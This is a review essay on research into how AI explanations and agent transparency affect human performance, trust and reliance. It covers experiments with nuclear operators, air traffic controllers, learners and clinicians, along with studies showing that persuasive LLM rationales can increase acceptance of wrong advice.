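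*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports how often people accepted the agent's recommendation when it was right. They accepted it 87% of the time at the middle transparency level, which included the agent's reasons. This was 11 percentage points more than at the lowest level, which had no reasons and so a rate of about 76%. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rate only to 89%. Each block had five missions in which the top plan was right, so the reasons led to roughly half an additional correct acceptance per person per block. Mercado and colleagues found that trust and perceived usability also rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

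The result is a counterexample to the idea that more to read always means slower or harder work. But the task suited explanations unusually well. Participants had to compare the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, and the middle level displayed the agent's assessment of the same factors. Reading the explanation may have replaced work people would otherwise have done themselves, which could explain why their workload stayed the same. The agent's mistakes also came from facts it had not taken into account, so someone who could see its reasons had a good chance of noticing what was missing. And the agent was wrong in more than a third of missions, so checking its reasons was far more worthwhile than it would be with a machine that almost never fails.

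### The record of the SAT model

Other experiments on the model produced less consistent results. Bhaskara reviewed five experiments, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, and found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, while further information often added little and sometimes did harm. In one experiment, an agent recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. At the middle level, the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. At the highest level, it also stated how old the report was. The researchers had not intended the report's age to indicate the agent's confidence, but it seemed to create ambiguity, and Bhaskara lists the experiment among those in which additional information worsened some aspect of performance.

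Only one of the five experiments measured situation awareness. Showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. However, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports another experiment, in which operators managing unmanned vehicles performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, although they seemed to find that version less usable.

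Skraaning and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2020 and concluded that it was too early to call the model either verified or validated. Verification would mean showing that an interface presents the levels its designers say it does. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface, and that displays from the laboratory that developed the model were inconsistent with each other. A review by Bhaskara and colleagues, also from 2020, independently noted the inconsistency. If level 2 means different things in two experiments, a success in one is a poor predictor of the result in the other.

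Validating the model would mean showing that its levels have the effects it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues found the best support for these effects in task performance and trust, but even that was inconsistent. Workload results were mostly weak and statistically insignificant, or applied to only some dimensions of workload. Results on situation awareness were sparse. They describe the effects in one study as small, but the printed values, 0.6 to 0.7, would be very large and are probably missing a zero. They also wanted a control condition, because comparing levels with each other cannot show what the lowest level contributes.

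A wider search by van de Merwe and colleagues gave more favourable results. They started from 1,714 database records, dropped the requirement that studies use a particular model, and ended up with 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance when people judged an agent's proposals, or when they supervised an agent and could take over from it. In one experiment, with more transparency, people accepted more of the agent's correct proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones. By contrast, the AI explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

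The review also gives some support to the claim about workload. Only two experiments found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the displays. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The other studies that reported workload found no change or a decrease. But the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small experiment can easily miss a modest increase, so counting significant and insignificant results cannot show that seeing more of how the machine works adds no workload.

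The choice of participants is an even larger weakness when the evidence is applied to skilled operators. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that subject-matter experts took part in only four of the 17 studies. Two of those tested car drivers, one tested airline pilots and one tested nuclear operators. None of the nine military studies was among the four. Most of the evidence for transparency in expert work therefore comes from students and members of the public who were doing the work for the first time.

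### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The nuclear study is a much better test because its participants were licensed operating crews working in simulators of a complete power plant. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) reported three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, crews worked with automation that controls or protects individual parts of a plant. This automation included controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved, and crews also had dedicated displays for controllers and programs. In Experiment 2, the automation also gave spoken feedback.

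In Experiment 3, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting up a cold plant while the crew monitored it and stepped in when the agent was interrupted. The transparent version added screens showing the agent's current step, past and ongoing activity, planned actions and any alerts. Without these screens, crews had to infer what the agent was doing from the state of the plant.

van de Merwe and colleagues summarise how the crews did with transparent displays compared with less transparent ones:

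| Measure | Automation of components (Experiments 1 and 2) | Automation of procedures (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achieving operating goals | Better | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in Experiment 1, better in Experiment 2 | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |

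Experiments 1 and 2 are the best evidence here that experts can benefit from seeing more of how the machine works. In Experiment 2, crews' awareness improved when the feedback included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, so the reasons seem to have been useful. But the crews rated their own awareness, so the gains in detecting and responding to problems are more convincing.

Skraaning and Jamieson say in their abstract that Experiment 3 failed to replicate the earlier benefits, but crews were also worse at detecting deviations with the agent's screens, which suggests possible harm. They also verified system information less often. They may have become complacent, or the screens may have made some checking unnecessary. Crews achieved their goals equally well with or without the screens, and one poor result among several measures may be chance. The review gives only the direction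 of each result, so its summary doesn't show how many more deviations crews missed with the screens, or how much time the displays saved in the earlier experiments.

A later remark by the same two researchers, writing with Joe, fits the darker interpretation. Skraaning and colleagues say that a 2009 experiment, for which they cite the 2019 paper, demonstrated that seeing more of how automation works can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. If they mean Experiment 3, the crews' workload ratings do not show overload. The crews could still have been distracted, because a screen can draw someone's eyes away from an alarm without making the work feel harder.

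The location of the information may explain part of the difference. An operator looking at a valve hardly has to shift her attention to see, right beside it, that a controller is closing it. The agent's activity appeared on separate screens, like the panel below the Minecraft window. But the component experiments also used some separate displays, and the crew's role changed along with the automation, from running the plant to watching an agent run it. All the participants were licensed operators, so the experiments did not test whether novices would have benefited more.

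### Navigators and air traffic controllers

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, reports that transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, and recommends showing operators the reasoning of autonomous systems. This is encouraging for skilled users, but the navigators' task was closer to that of the Minecraft viewers than to that of the builders, because it consisted of interpreting the display.

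Air traffic controllers have less attention to spare. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experts and 10 students at a French aviation school. The experts, mostly instructors, averaged 15 years' operational experience. A genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, proposed route changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the solution and the instructions for carrying it out. The other added a heatmap of the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

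Brain recordings (EEG) indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap (*F*(1, 19) = 5.22, *p* = .034). The researchers found no sign that the reduction differed between experts and students (*p* = .94), although 21 people are too few to rule out a difference. The effect was small compared with the variation between people, and the type of display accounted for about 1.6% of all the variation in the workload index.

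In interviews, the experts nevertheless preferred the display without the heatmap. They feared that the colours would clutter the screen, hide critical information and narrow their attention. Participants thought the heatmap would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. In a questionnaire, people were somewhat more willing to use the tool with the heatmap (*p* = .048), but that result combines the experts with students, who liked the heatmap more. Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or safely anyone resolved the conflicts, so it is unclear whether the experts were right to be wary. Earlier research that they cite suggests that controllers want an explanation when they have to document a decision or when the AI's advice conflicts with their own judgement. When the AI recommends what they already expected, they often have no use for its reasons.

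## The view that guidance is redundant for people who already know

Since the 1990s, educational psychologists have studied what happens when people get explanations of things they already know. If a student already understands a circuit, a diagram with every step spelled out tells her nothing new, and she may learn less from it than from a bare diagram. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues named this effect in a 2003 review of teaching techniques, *The expertise reversal effect*. If AI explanations work the same way, they can be accurate, clear and useful to beginners and still make skilled users perform worse.

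### How help becomes a burden

The usual account of expertise reversal comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a few new items in working memory at a time. They get around this limit with schemas, organised patterns of knowledge in long-term memory that let them treat many items as one. A beginner making stairs in Minecraft has to think about the planks, the crafting table and the pattern in which to lay the planks out, while an experienced player treats all of this as a single step.

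Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, argues that schemas also direct what people attend to and do next. A novice has no schema for the task, so she tries one thing after another and checks whether each one worked. This search fills her working memory and leaves little room for learning. Guidance can stand in for the missing schema by telling her exactly what to do.

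An expert recognises the situation, and her schema already supplies the next step. If guidance gives her the same information, she has to match it to what she knows and check that the two agree, which uses working memory without teaching her anything. This may take even more effort if the guidance describes the task differently from the way she thinks about it. People with intermediate knowledge can use guidance for the unfamiliar parts of a task and their own schemas for the rest.

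Cognitive load theorists distinguish intrinsic load, the effort a task itself requires, from extraneous load, the effort people waste because of how the material is designed. Reading an explanation may be part of the intrinsic load for a novice who is learning the task, but it is extraneous load for an expert.

All of this assumes that the expert reads the guidance. Kalyuga expects harm especially when people cannot avoid processing it. His 2018 article for teachers, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, illustrates this with an experiment on extracts from Shakespeare. Some readers saw only the original text, and others also saw notes embedded line by line, with a modern translation and interpretation. Novices understood the extracts better with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts who had the notes reported a higher cognitive load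 and could not help checking the interpretations against their own.

Where the guidance appears may matter. Kalyuga's 2007 review covers another experiment, in which schoolchildren understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above the difficult words, while university students did better with a glossary at the end. Readers can ignore a glossary more easily than a definition printed above the word. The panel in the Minecraft experiment was more like the glossary, since it sat below the game and players could ignore it. If redundancy slowed the experts in that experiment, they must have kept looking at the panel anyway.

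### Training people until the text gets in the way

*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1998) shows the change most clearly. In its experiments, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams either alone or with explanatory text embedded in them, so that they did not have to look back and forth between text and diagram. At first, trainees with the embedded text did much better, scoring 1.67 standard deviations higher on a test of operation and troubleshooting and 1.89 higher on a test of finding faults.

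The researchers then gave everyone the same intensive training. The text's advantage shrank, then reversed after more training. Trainees who had only the diagram now scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.88 higher on the second. They also rated their material as easier to learn from.

Kalyuga's review gives comparable figures for four later experiments, in which researchers again trained people over several weeks. Some of the experiments used worked examples, or problems with the solution set out step by step. The figures are positive when the version with more guidance led to higher scores and negative when the version with less guidance did.

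| More guidance compared with less | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with or without text, operation and troubleshooting (1998) | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Wiring diagram with or without text, fault-finding (1998) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with or without narration (2000) | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples or problem-solving, programs for relay circuits (2001) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
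| Worked examples or problem-solving, switching equations (2001) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples or free exploration, switching equations (2001) | 0.69 | −0.33 |

In every row, guidance became less useful as people learned. In one row it never became harmful, and in another it didn't help even at the start, when the trainees already had some familiarity with the subject. A full reversal, in which the format that works better for novices works worse for experts, is therefore not inevitable. Even where one occurs, as Kalyuga points out, experts usually still outperform novices with every format.

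These experiments have an advantage over the Minecraft one, which sorted players by their existing speed. Its fast and slow players may have differed in age, motivation or general quickness as well as skill. Kalyuga and colleagues trained their participants themselves, so the change is easier to attribute to what people had learned.

The experiments were small. The 1998 comparisons included 17 people at the start and 30 after training. If the 30 were split evenly between the formats, a 95% confidence interval for the reversal on the first test runs from about 1.2 standard deviations worse with text to 0.3 better. On the fault-finding test, it runs from about 1.6 worse to 0.1 worse. The evidence that text lost its large advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed performance.

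### The average over many experiments

*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) is a meta-analysis of expertise reversal that combined 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants and 176 effect sizes. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Learning & the Brain's summary for teachers, people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (*d* = 0.505), while people with more knowledge learned more with low support (*d* = −0.428).

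If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen novice with high support would outscore one with low support about 64% of the time, while a knowledgeable learner with low support would outscore one with high support about 62% of the time. The differences are noticeable, but many individuals would not fit the pattern. The summary gives no confidence interval for either figure, and support may have done knowledgeable people no harm in some of the studies averaged.

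The effect was stronger in older students, strongest in higher education, and weaker in languages and the humanities. These differences make it more relevant to adults who use AI for technical work, though university students are still learners.

The two averages also nearly cancel out. In a study with equal numbers of beginners and experts, high support would seem to make a difference of only about 0.04 standard deviations. An AI experiment that reports one average for everyone could therefore miss both a benefit to beginners and a harm to experts.

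Another meta-analysis comes closer to professional work. Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education*, combined 35 studies of training in diagnosis, by which they mean working out what is wrong with a patient or what a pupil has failed to understand. Most participants were students of medicine, nursing or teaching, and a few studies trained practising nurses or teachers. Instructional support helped overall (*g* = 0.39, on nearly the same scale as *d*), but its value depended on the kind of support:

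| Kind of support | Less knowledge (95% interval) | More knowledge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, such as a worked solution | 0.52 (0.25 to 0.79) | 0.18 (−0.31 to 0.67) |
| Prompts, such as a hint or a request to explain one's reasoning | 0.39 (0.20 to 0.57) | 0.61 (0.22 to 1.01) |

Examples seemed to help less knowledgeable people more, as cognitive load theory would suggest. For people with more knowledge, the result is compatible with anything from moderate harm to a substantial benefit. Chernikova and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the two groups (*p* < .001), but the intervals overlap so much that comparing them directly gives a *p*-value of about .23. The estimated benefit of prompts was larger for people who knew more, though that difference was not significant. Many of the studies combined several kinds of support, so the figures do not isolate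 the effect of examples or prompts alone. They are still a reason to doubt that knowledgeable people need less help of every kind, since someone who gains little from reading a solution may gain more from a question that makes her think.

Written explanations during a lesson are the form of guidance most like an AI's explanation. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned statistical data analysis from a text and a computer program, with or without such explanations. The researchers found a reversal when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they had to recall it. They created their "experts" by giving some students an introductory text with additional examples and illustrations, which few employers would consider enough to make someone an expert.

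### From lessons to work

Kalyuga states that "expertise" in this research means narrow skill at a task, not professional mastery. By the definition in his 2007 review, even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. The fast Minecraft players were experts in roughly this sense, because they were quick at building one house. A pilot or a surgeon has schemas for a far wider range of situations, but she also encounters cases that none of them fits. In those cases she is closer to a novice, and guidance may provide knowledge she lacks. If the redundancy view is right, explanations should hold professionals back mainly in routine work.

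The studies also measured how much people learned, by testing them after they had studied the material. A knowledgeable student may do worse on such a test because she spent time reading worked solutions when practice would have taught her more. Kalyuga himself uses this idea to explain experiments in which more advanced students learned more from imagining a procedure than from studying it again. Lost practice could matter to a doctor who relies on an AI for years, but it would not slow down someone who is building a house right now.

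Other explanations for the reversal also apply better to lessons than to work. In one experiment that Kalyuga reviewed, less knowledgeable readers gained from extra explanations in a science text, while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparser version. The researchers thought the gaps made knowledgeable readers think more actively. Learning & the Brain adds a motivational explanation from the meta-analysis, that heavy support may reduce a capable student's sense of autonomy. If a reversal comes from passive reading or boredom, it is poor evidence that an explanation will delay a busy expert who wants to finish a task.

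The theory's claim that comparing two versions of the same information takes effort carries over most directly to work. An expert who checks an AI's reasons against her own makes this effort whether she is studying or working. At work, the guidance also competes for her attention with a task that continues while she reads. Learning experiments give some evidence for this effort, mainly from people's ratings of difficulty and occasionally from reading times, but they do not measure how many seconds it takes someone doing a job.

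### Knowing the task without knowing the AI

AI explanations also differ from most teaching materials in that they are at least partly about the AI. The text in the wiring diagrams was about circuits, which the trainees came to understand. But someone can have built hundreds of houses in Minecraft and still not know when her software partner will stop to fetch stone. Similarly, a description of MCAS would not have been redundant for the Lion Air pilots, however many hours they had flown.

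Skill at the task can still make an explanation redundant if the AI works much as an expert would. A skilled player can often predict what a sensible partner will do by asking herself what she would do in its place. Paleja and colleagues suspected something like this in Minecraft. If the AI reaches its answers in an unfamiliar way, its explanation gives even an expert new information, though it may be harder for her to absorb because it doesn't match her schemas. According to the theory, an explanation takes up her attention whether or not it tells her anything new.

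People also learn about an AI by using it. After a year with the same system, an operator may have a reliable mental model of it and may no longer learn anything from an explanation that helped her in the first week. The Minecraft experiment had one round per panel, so it could not detect this change.

This distinction may explain why the licensed nuclear crews studied by Skraaning and Jamieson gained from displays of automatic activity beside each component. The displays showed what the automation was doing at that moment, which the crews could not have known from training alone. If expertise at the task made all such information redundant, these hard-to-overlook displays should have bothered the crews. The small air traffic control study also found no sign that its heatmap eased experts' workload less than students'.

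Sometimes people need knowledge of the task before they can use an explanation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 English speakers to judge whether a neural network had correctly identified handwritten digits. To explain each answer, the system showed three similar images from its training data. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and the other half were numerals from Kannada, a southern Indian language, which participants were unlikely to know. The network was wrong in 18 of 42 cases.

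Excluding neutral ratings, people recognised 77% of the network's errors with familiar digits and 43% with unfamiliar ones. When the network was right, they also judged familiar digits faster (11.5 seconds on average, compared with 13.3) and rated the explanations as more helpful. Everyone saw explanations, so the study did not measure what the examples added. But the results suggest why examples may help beginners little. Someone who has read digits since childhood knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether two similar images show the same number.

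Ford and Keane describe a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations from a decision-support system increased trust among experts but not among other users. They suggest that the experts could combine the explanations with what they already knew. Kalyuga's 2007 review includes a related result from teaching, where the least knowledgeable students could not use the help they were given because they lacked the basic concepts. An explanation may therefore be most useful to someone who knows enough to understand it but could not have predicted it.

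An explanation can also affect people who learn nothing about the task from it. In an earlier experiment that Ford and Keane describe, Kenny and colleagues (2021) showed some people a neural network's answers with similar examples, and others only the answers. The network was identifying Arabic numerals, which all the participants were expert at reading. People who saw the examples still recognised the network's errors as errors, but judged them less wrong than the other group did.

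### Paying attention to a practised skill

Research on sport offers a separate reason why paying attention to the wrong thing may hurt skilled people. With practice, movements become largely automatic, and a player may disrupt them by thinking about how she performs them. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, an essay that cites several papers by the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues, compares this with expertise reversal in teaching. Novices performed well when they focused on their technique or on accuracy, but experts did worse under those conditions and better when they had to be fast.

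Reading an explanation panel is only somewhat like thinking about one's own movements in sport. A golfer who thinks about her swing is paying attention to her own skill, while a panel about a partner's reasoning draws attention away from the reader's skill. If people perform practised movements best when they don't think about them, thinking about something else might do no harm and could even help. Reading a panel could still slow an expert builder by dividing their attention, but the findings on sport are not good evidence for that.

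The comparison is more relevant when an AI explains what it has inferred about the user. In Minecraft, experts were slower when the panel also showed how the program classified their behaviour. This may have made them self-conscious about play that had been fluent. However, seeing a label such as "chopping wood" is very different from attending to one's hand movements, and the additional reading could explain the delay just as well.

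Something similar might happen when experts judge at a glance. Ford and Keane discuss research in which fingerprint experts outperformed novices even with poor images, apparently because they did not have to analyse each print feature by feature. An AI that justified a match with a list of features might lead an examiner to work through the list when she would otherwise have recognised the match at once. Ford and Keane suggest that some explanations may slow experts down on familiar material, but they inferred this from earlier research and did not test it.

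## The view that explanations do harm by persuading

Researchers who hold the persuasion view think the main danger of explanations is that a fluent reason makes an answer more convincing, whether or not the answer is right. Even a skilled person may give up a correct judgement because of it, and this can happen without the explanation slowing them down. Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph of a mole and correctly thinks it is harmless. An AI labels it a melanoma and gives an irregular border and uneven colour as its reasons. The explanation takes her three seconds to read and sounds like something a colleague might say, so she changes her diagnosis.

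Skilled people have more to lose from this than beginners do. Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by *a* and of wrong answers by *b*, their accuracy changes by

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and an expert who sees only its answers accepts 98% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If explanations make every answer more convincing, they can raise her acceptance of right answers by at most 2 percentage points and her acceptance of wrong answers by up to 80. Her accuracy could then rise by at most 1.7 points but fall by as much as 12.8. A beginner who accepts 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones could gain up to 25.2 points and lose at most 6.4. The expert can gain more than 1.7 points only if explanations help her recognize wrong answers.

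### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large study to show that explanations lead people to accept wrong advice when making actual decisions. In two of the three tasks, people judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was mostly positive or mostly negative. They got advice from a neural network that classified text. The researchers chose reviews so that the network was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The third task had 20 questions from a law-school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time and unaided people 67%. Each condition had about 100 participants.

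For the reviews, most explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. No program at the time could explain the law-school answers well, so one of the researchers wrote those explanations. When the AI had picked a wrong option, participants read a short, logical-sounding argument for it, similar to the arguments LLMs now produce for their own wrong answers.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the highlights, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, so a large average benefit is unlikely. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

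A result from the pilot study suggests that the harm came from persuasion and not from the effort of reading. Some participants saw highlights for both the positive and the negative reading of a review. They had more to take in, but the highlights did less to make them follow wrong advice. If reading effort had caused the harm, the extra highlights should have made it worse. Bansal and colleagues think that seeing support for the other reading prompted people to consider it.

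The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to trust it less, however convincing its highlights were. An expert who finds an AI's mistakes obvious might be protected in the same way.

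However, the participants were online workers who had passed a short screening test, not experts. The researchers also recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell whether an explanation had persuaded someone to abandon a correct judgement or had supplied an answer to someone who had no opinion.

### When the answer and the reason come apart

An AI can give a right answer for a wrong reason. It might identify a bird correctly but describe a wing bar that the species doesn't have. A beginner may accept the answer and learn something false about the bird, while an expert who notices the mistake may reject the right answer.

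Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this with 136 people who had different levels of birdwatching skill. Participants identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. The explanations were either text or example images, and each person saw both correct and incorrect explanations. The first answers let the researchers see when someone abandoned a correct identification and when someone corrected a wrong one. They also introduced a measure, Deception of Reliance, of how much incorrect explanations mislead people compared with correct ones.

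Spitzer and colleagues reasoned that experts could use their knowledge of habitat, migration and the differences between males and females to override bad advice, while beginners would be easier to mislead. Across the whole sample, incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it. But everyone saw an explanation in the second phase, so the study shows that good and bad explanations have different effects, not whether people would have done better with the advice alone.

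In medicine, Federico Cabitza and his colleagues have described a related problem as the white box paradox. A black box is a system whose workings nobody can see, and a white box is one whose workings are shown, in this case to help doctors catch its errors. As *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) defines the paradox, an explanation that seems persuasive can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong, so that it does no good or causes harm.

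Bergomi and colleagues asked ten experienced clinicians in Pavia to review predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The predictions came from conventional machine-learning models trained on patient records. Each clinician saw ten cases with three kinds of explanation. Half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

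That alarming figure is weak evidence that the explanations persuaded anyone. No clinician saw the predictions alone, so the agreement rate might have been just as high without explanations. The researchers also showed the right predictions first, to avoid prejudicing clinicians against the system, and this may have built trust before the errors began. They counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so a clinician who agreed with it may still have had a reasonable medical opinion.

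### Reasons written by language models

The highlights in the 2021 study were calculated from the classifier's behaviour, whereas an LLM writes its reasons the same way it writes its answers, by producing likely text. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a rationale is a plausible story that fits the answer and gives no real insight into how the model reached it. The rationale can therefore be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

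Readers seem to take this fluency as a sign of accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's own confidence. According to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, it found that people who read the model's explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations also made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Length may therefore do harm both by taking more time to read and by making the answer look better supported than it is.

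If explanations do harm by persuading, more persuasive explanations should do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 members of the public, who read a short profile and judged whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction and, for most participants, an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles of explanation were about equally long, so length is unlikely to explain any differences in their effects.

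The neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance compared with the prediction alone (*p* = .03). The increase was less certain with the mildly persuasive ones (*p* < .09), and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found the language overblown. Telling an LLM to tone down its rhetoric might not solve the problem, since an ordinary reason in plain language was apparently enough to increase reliance.

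Persuasive wording may also have made participants less likely to outperform the AI. About 30% of those who saw only predictions and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. These are the people one would want checking an AI, since they catch more of its errors than they add. But the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also used a model from 2024. The researchers compared its explanations with text from newer models and did not expect the results to change much, but they did not test this on people.

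A convincing explanation does not always change what people decide. The same paper describes work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used LLMs to turn technical explanations into short stories. Around nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the technical versions, and readers tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. But the stories did not change how often readers agreed with the model's decisions.

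### Good proposals that screeners rejected

The most direct evidence that LLM explanations can mislead people doing real work comes from a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Lane and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 proposals from its 2024 competition on health equity. Screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, so screeners could check them against facts, and others were a matter of judgement. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind each recommended failure. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale.

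In the April 2025 version of the paper, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Rationales made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. When the AI recommended failing it on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without one. This makes sense if rationales work by persuasion. A screener can look up whether a proposal has a working prototype, but no fact would settle whether its idea is original, so a well-phrased argument from GPT-4 that it isn't can sway the screener.

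Following the AI more often is harmful only if the AI is wrong. Lane and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 revision of the paper. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press report that quotes the revision, says that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should have advanced. Screeners also correctly overruled the AI less often. The researchers attribute this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

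Screeners may be easier to persuade to reject a proposal than to approve one. Okoone, a technology consultancy that summarised the revision, says the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also doesn't commit anyone to spending money, and the rationale gives the screener a justification. According to Okoone, screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time overall, with or without rationales, compared with 54% when they had no AI. If so, the rationales changed total agreement little and mainly affected rejections. They also led screeners to advance fewer weak proposals, so an organisation that fears bad investments more than missed opportunities might accept this result.

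The harm depends partly on how one measures the quality of decisions. The researchers compared screeners' decisions with the views of four experts, who can be wrong about which health ventures are promising. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reported that screeners in both AI conditions outperformed those without AI, and that rationales brought no further improvement. In the 2026 analysis, the rationales cancelled the benefit of the advice. In both versions, the extra compliance did not improve decisions, but the claim that it made them worse is less certain.

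The experiment is also limited evidence about skilled people. In the 2025 analysis, the effects were the same for 72 "experts" as for 156 community screeners. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, reviewers or financial sponsors. A sponsor may know less about health care than a community screener who is a nurse. Lane and colleagues suggest that skill in questioning AI protects people, and they regard this skill as separate from knowledge of the subject.

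They found some evidence for this in records of mouse activity. When the AI recommended a failure on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its recommendation overrode it more often, particularly if it came with a rationale. Perhaps they checked the rationale and found it false. But people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more for that reason, so the clicks do not show that reading closely made anyone more critical. Other researchers think that whether people follow wrong advice depends mainly on how much effort it takes to check.

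### Whether skilled readers see through a bad reason

Defenders of explanations reply that a reason gives an expert something to check. If an AI only labels a mole a melanoma, a doctor can accept or reject the label, but if it also gives an irregular border as the reason, she can look at the border. If the border is smooth, she has caught a mistake that the label alone would not have revealed. On this view, the people in most persuasion experiments followed bad reasons because they did not know enough to recognise them.

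A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 tested both groups. A team led by Orson Xu of Columbia University had nearly 800 people, some of them primary care physicians and the others laypeople, diagnose skin conditions from images. They had help from an AI that gave a bare prediction, a prediction with similar images, or a prediction with an explanation written by LLM. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports these changes in accuracy:

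| Group and condition | Prediction alone | Prediction with LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, AI wrong | −14.6% | −21.1% |
| Physicians, overall | +25.8% | +17.7% |

When the AI was right, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. Laypeople also became more confident in wrong answers. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague reason may be harder to contradict because it fits almost any picture.

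Physicians mostly resisted being persuaded by incorrect AI assistance. MIT IMES writes that it did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says more cautiously that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had explanations, which seem to have helped them recognise which of their answers were doubtful. This is good evidence for the reply, though not every clinician will respond in the same way.

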